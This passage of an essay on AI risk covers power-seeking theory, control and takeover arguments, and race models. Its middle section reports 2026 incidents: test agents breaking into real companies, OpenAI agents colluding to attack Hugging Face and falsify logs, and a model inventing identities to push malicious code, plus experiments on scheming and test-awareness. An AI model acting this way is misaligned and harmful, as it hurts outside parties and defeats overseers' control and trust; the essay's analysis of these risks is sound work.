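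Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, takes a position between the two. The leading companies plan to train models to have good character, have AI systems supervise one another, and monitor them closely. Irving told Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that this combination could work but nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so success with today's models may not carry over. His view supports the premise as worded, because engineers shouldn't call a method reliable if they can't explain why it would work in the conditions that matter most, but it doesn't support MIRI's stronger claim that a superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals.

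### Most aims favour power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it instrumental convergence. His argument, as quoted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Examples include having money and staying switched on. An agent would also have reason to resist changes to its goals, because with new goals it would stop working towards the old ones.

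*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, which makes it possible to prove theorems about power. For example, an agent might be able to accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between B, C and D. Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst, 6 put A first, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. If staying on opened up ten outcomes instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one case in eleven. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general theorems along these lines in 2021. Roughly, for every set of preferences that favours the option with fewer possibilities, swapping the outcomes around gives several that favour the option with more.

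Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's establish it. The small example has a similar weakness because it counts every ranking equally. Developers choose aims deliberately, and a developer who rewards a model for accepting shutdown is trying to put A at the top. Finding power useful is also far from seizing it, just as most people could use more money but very few steal it.

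Another critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, worked out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found some bias towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no bias towards survival, and would give at most even odds that such an agent acts to preserve itself. The example above suggests otherwise because it treats shutdown as a single outcome. An agent may care about what happens after it is gone, and the world can go on without it in many ways.

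*The Veto Variable* replies that the incentive to avoid human interference doesn't depend on how the goals are chosen. If an agent has to keep running to achieve a goal, any person who can stop it puts that goal at risk. The paper concedes that this argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it cannot predict what the agent will do.

An AI can even have an incentive to preserve human control. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a model in which an AI leaves a person in charge of its off-switch because it shares the person's interests and the person sometimes has information it lacks. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the AI simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the person block the action in the bad case, the expected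 value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. But this incentive depends on shared goals, and for an AI with different goals the person's veto is an obstacle. The case for instrumental convergence is therefore strongest for agents that are already misaligned.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because one often cannot tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. Whether a fortune is more useful than an army, for example, depends on the goal. Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the premise is weaker for the agents people can study now than for the ones they fear.

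Whether an agent would seek power also depends heavily on how far its goals extend. Bales contrasts a trading system that must give advice on one trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has little use for power, while the second can always use more and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such open-ended goals.

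The evidence for this premise used to be almost entirely theoretical. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed it in 2023 and found many cases of AI systems exploiting badly specified objectives, but no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes. That gap has since narrowed. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI sought resources and internet access in the summer of 2026.

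### Capable systems could overcome resistance

Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at the human level, because once computers could do a task, they have generally gone on to do it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best. But Go is a favourable case, because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself any number of times, which isn't possible with wars or elections.

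*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that people dominate physically stronger animals because they plan and coordinate better, and that a superintelligence would have the same advantage over people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that AGI could design new weapons and get into the factories that make them.

An AI might not need to seize much power. Bales notes that AI systems may come to outnumber people, and that people may already have given them a great deal of military and economic power. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* predicts that shrewd agents will embed themselves in power grids and financial systems. A government could still switch them off, but doing so would also cut the country's electricity.

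*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that an AI would have a rational motive to attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success, and that the classic arguments tend to assume takeover would be easy. If it would be difficult, even a badly misaligned AI might do better to behave.

Whether it would come easily depends partly on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. The best-known sceptic is Thorstad, whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest sceptical papers. He argues that research gets harder once researchers have made the easy discoveries, and that a single slow step, such as building chip factories, can hold up all the faster ones.

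Defenders of the premise can accept slower growth, since a system that takes ten years to outclass people still outclasses them. But a system that improves that slowly also faces other AI systems, some of them working for its opponents, whereas one that pulls ahead in a few weeks faces only people. Thorstad's objection therefore makes a single unstoppable system less likely, though it doesn't refute the premise.

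### Whether people would lose out

Even if AI systems became very powerful, people might not become powerless. Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and so gains power to do things, while everyone else gains years of healthy life. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, so the argument needs a further step to show any loss for humans.

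He describes three ways people could lose. They might fall under the illegitimate control of AI systems, which he calls domination. They might become unable to build good lives for themselves (incapacitation). Or humanity might lose its say over where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement).

Domination requires rather special conditions. An AI that is too weak cannot control people, and one that is strong enough may have no reason to, since it can do the work better itself and has nothing to fear from them. Bales isn't sure whether there is a "Goldilocks zone" in between, where an AI can control people and still has something to gain from it. Even if there is, trade might suit the AI better than force, because people would fight back with AI systems of their own.

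*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to examine how powerful groups come to coexist, and concludes that a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or deliberately stay out of their way. But this comparison assumes that both sides are powerful, so it becomes less reassuring as the AI surpasses people and they have less to offer it or threaten it with.

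Incapacitation doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because an AI with unlimited goals might take what people need to live, as the extinction doctrine predicts. Disenfranchisement is possible even if people live well. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, and people have no say over nearly all of what happens afterward. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is vastly more capable than people and has unlimited goals, but much weaker otherwise.

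### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

All this assumes that the AI is misaligned. In the November 2025 essay "Control Inversion", Aguirre argues that people could not control even a superintelligence that was on their side.

He treats alignment and control as separate things. Parents are aligned with their small children and try hard to keep them safe, but the children do not control them. An employee may disagree with the chief executive about everything and still do as he is told. According to Aguirre, people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they can do five things:

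- understand what it is doing and why
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency.

He gives three reasons why people could not do these things with a superintelligence. First, control is a contest, and a superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than people are. Second, the difference in speed and complexity would make control meaningless even if the system were perfectly aligned. He compared this to a fern trying to control General Motors when he spoke to Clearer Thinking. Third, companies and governments won't build adequate controls even where they could, because they are in a hurry, save money by delegating, and may let systems spread beyond anyone's reach.

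The contest matters only if the system resists, so that reason is no stronger than the four premises it rests on. The difference in speed and complexity is the new part. Aguirre explains it with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as he does. If he sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If he takes an hour to think about a question, his staff wait more than two days for the answer.

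Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter *Import AI 435* how a chief executive can lose control of a company even though nobody there wants to get rid of him. The company can't function if every decision waits for him, so the staff find well-meaning ways to work around him. They bring him fewer questions and shorter summaries, which have to leave out nearly everything. He can still dismiss anyone he likes, but he no longer knows enough to tell whom he should dismiss. Clark found this analogy for directing highly capable AI "quite persuasive".

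This argument isn't conclusive. Shareholders who meet once a year and couldn't follow a company's daily business still have some control over it, because they choose the directors and can sell their shares. The chief executive could also order the company to wait for him. Aguirre would answer that a superintelligence that waits for people runs at human speed and so loses much of its purpose, and that a competitor might not wait. But competitive pressure to give up control doesn't show that control is impossible. Aguirre grants that controlled superintelligence might be achievable if developers proved mathematically that their systems would behave as specified and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would mean reversing almost everything the industry now does.

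He concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb" power rather than grant it, so a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

### Delegating to a faithful agent

If a superintelligence is faithful to its operator, it is not obvious that the operator has lost any power. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) sides with Aguirre, holding that if a friendly superintelligence knows better than people what will make them happy and safe, the AI is in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) asks whether control means dictating what other things do, or whether getting what one needs and wants matters more. A patient under anaesthetic dictates nothing to the surgeon, but she is more likely to get what she wants than if she tried to direct the operation.

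The patient, however, chose the surgeon and regains control when she wakes up a few hours later. Likewise, a president with loyal generals is more powerful than one without, as long as she can dismiss them. So whether delegating power means losing it seems to depend mostly on whether the person who delegates can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that as AI does more, human agency may depend less on approving each action than on keeping real authority over the system's objectives, its limits and the procedures for stepping in.

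*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes placing AI systems under fiduciary obligations similar to those of lawyers and doctors, whose clients also cannot check everything they do. The systems would have to be loyal, be open about what they are doing, and obtain informed consent for important decisions. Keeping a person informed is difficult when a system works at fifty times human speed, because the system has to decide which of its many decisions are important enough to mention and shorten its explanations until a person can follow them. The operator would have to trust the system to do both honestly.

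Dependence is a further problem. People gradually forget how to do work they have stopped doing. After AI systems had served it reliably for twenty years, a government might have nobody left who could run the tax system or plan a campaign, even though it kept the formal right to take the work back. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers some hope about scenarios in which people lose power to almost perfectly aligned AI systems. Because the systems aren't deceiving anyone, people could ask them in advance where things were heading and what to do about it. The page also cautions that people might not manage to act on the advice.

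"Absorb" is therefore too strong a word for what a faithful system would do at first. The operator would get much more of what it asked for, and a state with such a system would be formidable to its rivals. But the operator would lose the ability to check what the system is doing and to change its orders in time. Suppose a government tells its AI to defend an island, and the cabinet then meets for two hours to reconsider. If the AI works at fifty times human speed, it has had the equivalent of a hundred hours to carry out the original order.

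Some people would accept a permanent transfer of power to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) criticises what he calls handoverism, the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to an all-powerful AI. He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports this. Amodei said in late November 2026 that neither he nor Anthropic supports it. Williams thinks that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, suggest that they do.

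## What AI misbehaviour in 2025 and 2026 shows

In the summer of 2026, AI models taking security tests broke into the computers of real companies. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether AI systems are becoming adversaries, but they are easy to misread because a faulty tool and a hostile agent can do the same damage.

An AI system would seem to be an adversary if it kept its own aims from one task to the next, pursued them against instructions, hid what it was doing from people who could stop it, and looked for another way when they tried. An unreliable instrument, by contrast, does harm because of a fault or a careless order, and the harm ends when someone corrects the fault or the order.

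Some systems fit neither description. An agent may work on the task its operator set but break the operator's rules to finish it. Similarly, a builder who bribes an inspector so he can finish a client's house disobeys the law, hides the payment and gets round an obstacle, but he is still working towards the client's goal. Disobedience, concealment and adaptation are therefore weak evidence that a system is an adversary unless it also has aims of its own.

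### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They did not specify which machines the model was allowed to attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes what four versions of its model Claude then did:

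- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them scanners run by security companies. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account.
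- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into a stranger's system nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times over the course of the run, and also took over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

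Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents within six weeks. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it disclosed the first three and treated them mainly as operational failures, since the models had apparently mistaken the real companies for part of the exercise. TechSpot reports that the company blamed a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them keep working.

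The best evidence for the second comes from a comparison. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only 1 per cent of its steps. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

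Anthropic also reran the models many times from particular moments in the transcripts, with altered input. The results show what would have stopped each model.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Acknowledged that it might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11, but acted outside the exercise as often as before (about 45 per cent) |
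| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which machines were in scope | Stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Continued in 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent before |
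| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Continued in 23 per cent, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Always stopped |
| Internal model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed | Gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone |

An adversary with its own reasons for breaking into companies would be unlikely to stop just because someone offered it a way out. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but mostly assumed it had permission, so a clear prohibition was enough to stop it. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it continued even when it acknowledged that the systems might be real, and a reminder lost much of its effect after a few more turns. But it stopped using the original route once the target was unmistakably real.

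Anthropic found no attempt by the models in the four cases to hide what they had done, and no goal beyond the exercise. But there are faint signs that Mythos 5 was less than candid about its beliefs. When researchers interrupted it to ask about real-world harm, it admitted the possibility in 13 per cent of answers. This rose to 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also found signs of unstated doubt. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tools can produce plausible but false explanations.

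These are also rare events. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training, and found nothing else as serious.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. In July 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program using one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that other methods would not count. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

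Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody intended this. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they shared.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Some agents assigned work to others, set deadlines and vetoed plans. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging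 Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Most of the agents were trying to learn from Hugging Face how the automated scorer they expected to grade their work operated. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not actually running that check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

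The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned. A few held back, and one vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

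At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent did so, in small trials that METR found easy to spot. Their reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people, the clearest being the innocuous descriptions they attached to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face. Most agents also wrote out their plans in their reasoning, where OpenAI could read them, which suggests that they were not conspiring against OpenAI.

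METR acknowledges limits to its findings. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or what the agents did after 13 July, when some went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems.

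OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, long persistence and reward hacking (earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended). In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official channel, which may have made them more likely to use an unofficial one.

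There was also adaptation, some of it through training, which is easy to overlook. Agents took over the shared service in late June, and OpenAI replaced it and closed the weaknesses it had found. Two days after the replacement, agents found a new way in. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been training while the earlier opening existed. On DeepMind's definition of agency, it makes sense to count the training process as part of the system here, as one counts a missile's engineers. That process adapted to OpenAI's environment in a way OpenAI didn't want.

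### Deception in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the case in which AI looks most like an adversary. AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

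In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

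Here the model hid things from people and adapted when they resisted. Anthropic's finding that nothing was hidden in its own four cases therefore doesn't clear Mythos 5 in general. Anthropic says it has yet to assess the British transcripts.

AISI nevertheless believes that the agent was trying to solve the exercise, and that the deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think there was no permitted solution. But AISI admits that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent did the same in other runs where it had everything it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, inventing a false identity was more like playing a game than lying.

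Other companies have had similar problems. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record all such incidents and have the worst investigated for the agents' "motives".

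### What experiments add

Investigators of an incident have to work backwards from what happened, but experimenters can give a model a reason to misbehave and see whether it does.

*Evaluating and understanding scheming propensity in LLM agents* (2026), by Mia Hopman and colleagues, studied scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers put agents into realistic work settings where they could gain by protecting themselves from replacement, acquiring resources or preventing changes to their goals, and then varied the agents' instructions and incentives. The agents hardly ever schemed, even when the incentives were strong, and the researchers thought it unlikely that this was because the agents had recognised a test.

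The researchers could produce high rates of scheming by adding instructions designed to make an agent more goal-directed, but instructions taken from real products rarely had this effect. Even the induced scheming was fragile. In one setting, removing a single tool reduced the rate from 59 to 3 per cent. This is evidence against stable aims, because a system with a stable aim should look for another way to achieve it when it loses a tool. However, closer oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25 per cent.

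Experiments like these are informative only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments. The rate at which o3 secretly broke rules or took similar covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

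In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 behaved worse when it thought its surroundings were fake, because it concluded that nobody could get hurt. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its character is being tested, and worse if it thinks it is in a game. Either way, a test can give a misleading idea of what the model would do in a real situation.

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. An adversary would have good reason to sabotage the monitoring, so the test result counts against the adversary interpretation, at least for this model and to the extent that it treated the tests as real.

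The same report describes an accident that helps explain how concealment can arise. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. This happened without anyone giving the model a secret aim, because the training penalised it for being open.

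Anthropic tested the role of reward hacking more directly by putting nine models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated company. The ninth, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, attacked it in 38 per cent of runs.

### Engineering failures or early opposition

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the security executive McKerchar calls the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Much of the evidence supports him. People left connections open, set impossible tasks and, in one case, supplied an exit command that didn't work. Ordinary engineering can also reduce the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents became more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software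 it uses in its products.

Training also matters. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. The company released the other because its staff found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both later models. The later models' rates are still high, although Anthropic cautions that the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and that the models correctly believed it was a simulation.

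But bad containment explains only how the agents got out, not what they did next. An open connection doesn't explain why a program would invent several people and have them lobby a stranger. An impossible task doesn't explain why an agent deceived people even in runs where it could have solved the exercise honestly. The engineering account explains least well why some agents knew they were breaking the rules and carried on. Clearer instructions can fix a tool that misunderstood the original ones, but many of OpenAI's agents had already understood their instructions.

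Some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed their own tasks to help other agents. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. One agreed to end its run when other agents urged it to do so for the group's benefit, although it still had a very large budget left. These agents were no longer just maximising their own scores. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, or carried over habits from training in teamwork, but in both cases the group had taken on a shared project that no person had given it.

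People who expect AI to become an adversary can point to this and to the agents' silence towards the humans in charge. Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI and British incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. The incidents are also relevant to the argument that power helps with most aims. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR classified, 66 were interested in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure that might be useful later. They acquired access to other people's computers even though their ultimate aim was only to pass a test.

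Many of the agents stopped easily, which fits badly with the idea of early opposition. The internal Claude model gave up when it could do so without penalty, Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit, and Opus 4.7 obeyed an operator's note. An agent opposed to its operator would also have used Hugging Face's servers for something more ambitious than finding out how a test was marked. A clever adversary might hide its real aims until it was strong enough to act on them, and Schoen's results are a reason not to dismiss that possibility. But under this explanation, good behaviour is pretence and bad behaviour is a lapse, so almost no observation could count against it. It also fits badly with the agents' attack on a well-known company, which exposed them for little gain.

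The best explanation is that these agents were pursuing aims they took from their tasks, using methods they weren't allowed to use. The incidents support the premise that training doesn't reliably give an agent the aims its developers intended, because OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill but the agents aimed to pass the test. They don't show that AI systems have lasting aims of their own, or that they oppose people as such.

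The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face. The agents' goals conflicted with the company's, they planned around its defences, and they had enough skill to get in, so for those few days they were its adversaries in the full sense, though to OpenAI they were more like a disobedient workforce. Hugging Face's security team had to respond as it would to any other intruder, without knowing whether anyone had sent the agents or what they wanted.

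## How the framing changes arms-race reasoning

Governments have to decide how fast to build AI before anyone knows whether the misbehaviour of 2026 was a temporary engineering problem. The usual argument for racing is that a state gains nothing by holding back, because its rival will go ahead anyway. A simple game-theory model shows when that argument holds and how the risk of losing control of AI can make it fail.

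### A worked example

Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one races, it gains power over the other, so it scores +10 and the other scores −10. If both race, neither gains a lasting lead, and each scores −2 because of the expense and tension.

If the rival holds, a state gets 0 by holding and 10 by racing, so it should race. If the rival races, the state gets −10 by holding and −2 by racing, so it should still race. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states race and get −2 each, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and states can end up in it without being foolish or aggressive.

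In the game so far, AI is an instrument that always obeys whoever builds it. Now suppose that a racing state may lose control of its system, and that each state loses 100 if this happens, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. Let q be the probability of losing control if one state races, and r the probability if both do. r should be higher than q, because either project could fail and both would be hurried, with less time for safety.

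If q is 2 per cent, a state that races alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, and the state that holds can expect 0.98 × (−10) − 0.02 × 100 = −11.8. If both states hold, each gets 0 whatever the value of q. The table gives the results for several levels of risk.

| q (one races) | r (both race) | Lone racer gets | Lone holder gets | Each gets if both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
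| 0% | 0% | 10 | −10 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2% | 5% | 7.8 | −11.8 | −6.9 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% | 15% | −1 | −19 | −16.7 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10% | 20% | −1 | −19 | −21.6 | Hold, whatever the rival does |

With risks of 2 and 5 per cent, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma, but its outcome is worse. A leader could believe that a race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and still conclude, correctly on these numbers, that the country should join it.

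With risks of 10 and 15 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each state prefers to hold if the other holds (0 instead of −1) and to race if the other races (−16.7 instead of −19). Both outcomes are stable, so each state's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold. If p is the probability that the rival will hold, holding is worth −19(1 − p) and racing is worth −p − 16.7(1 − p). A state should therefore hold only if p is at least about 0.70, where the two are equal.

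With risks of 10 and 20 per cent, a state should hold even if its rival is racing. Joining in would make defeat less likely, but the extra risk of catastrophe would outweigh that benefit.

A fourth possibility is the game of chicken. If q is 5 per cent and r is 15 per cent, a lone racer gets 4.5, a lone holder gets −14.5, and each state gets −16.7 if both race. Each state wants to be the only one racing but would hold if it were sure the other would race, so looking reckless can be an advantage.

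Nobody knows q or r, and the scores of 10 and 100 are arbitrary, but the example shows how little pessimism is needed to change the answer. With these scores, racing alone stops being attractive once q passes one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, so a leader who thinks an AI would probably stay under control may still not want to race alone.

States act on their leaders' estimates of q and r, even when those estimates are wrong. A government that believes q and r are 2 and 5 per cent will race even if they are really 10 and 20. Its rival may believe they are 10 and 15, and would hold if it expected the first government to hold, but it can see that the first government will race, so it races too. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

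### What formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Teams take less care when there are more of them and when they are more hostile to one another.

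Competing teams also take less care when they know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping a few precautions would put it in front. If it knew nothing about its rivals, it would have less reason to think that a small sacrifice of safety would decide the race.

In that model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Its two states can pause, which makes development safe but slower, or race, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers, so it reflects opinion more than measurement.

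They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states, each of which would get nothing if the other won, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does.

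If the loser still gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint easier, provided the rival believed it, even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its model, exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries that don't trust each other may still accelerate, as in a stag hunt. The risks in this model include misuse and war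 as well as loss of control. A later RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

#### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

The economist David Tan comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Tan argues that once a race is under way, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe won't make a state stop if the catastrophe would hurt everyone equally. The state would suffer the same harm whether it or its rival caused the catastrophe, so the harm cancels out when the state compares racing with waiting, and only the prize affects its decision.

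In the worked example, this result depends on how much joining the race adds to the danger. Suppose the rival is already racing and joining in would add nothing, so q and r are both 20 per cent. Holding is worth 0.8 × (−10) − 20 = −28, and racing is worth 0.8 × (−2) − 20 = −21.6. Racing is better, and would still be better if both risks were 50 per cent, because the last term is the same in both sums. But if joining in raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, holding is better. A state that can't stop its rival should therefore ask how much danger its own entry would add, which may be small even if the technology is very dangerous.

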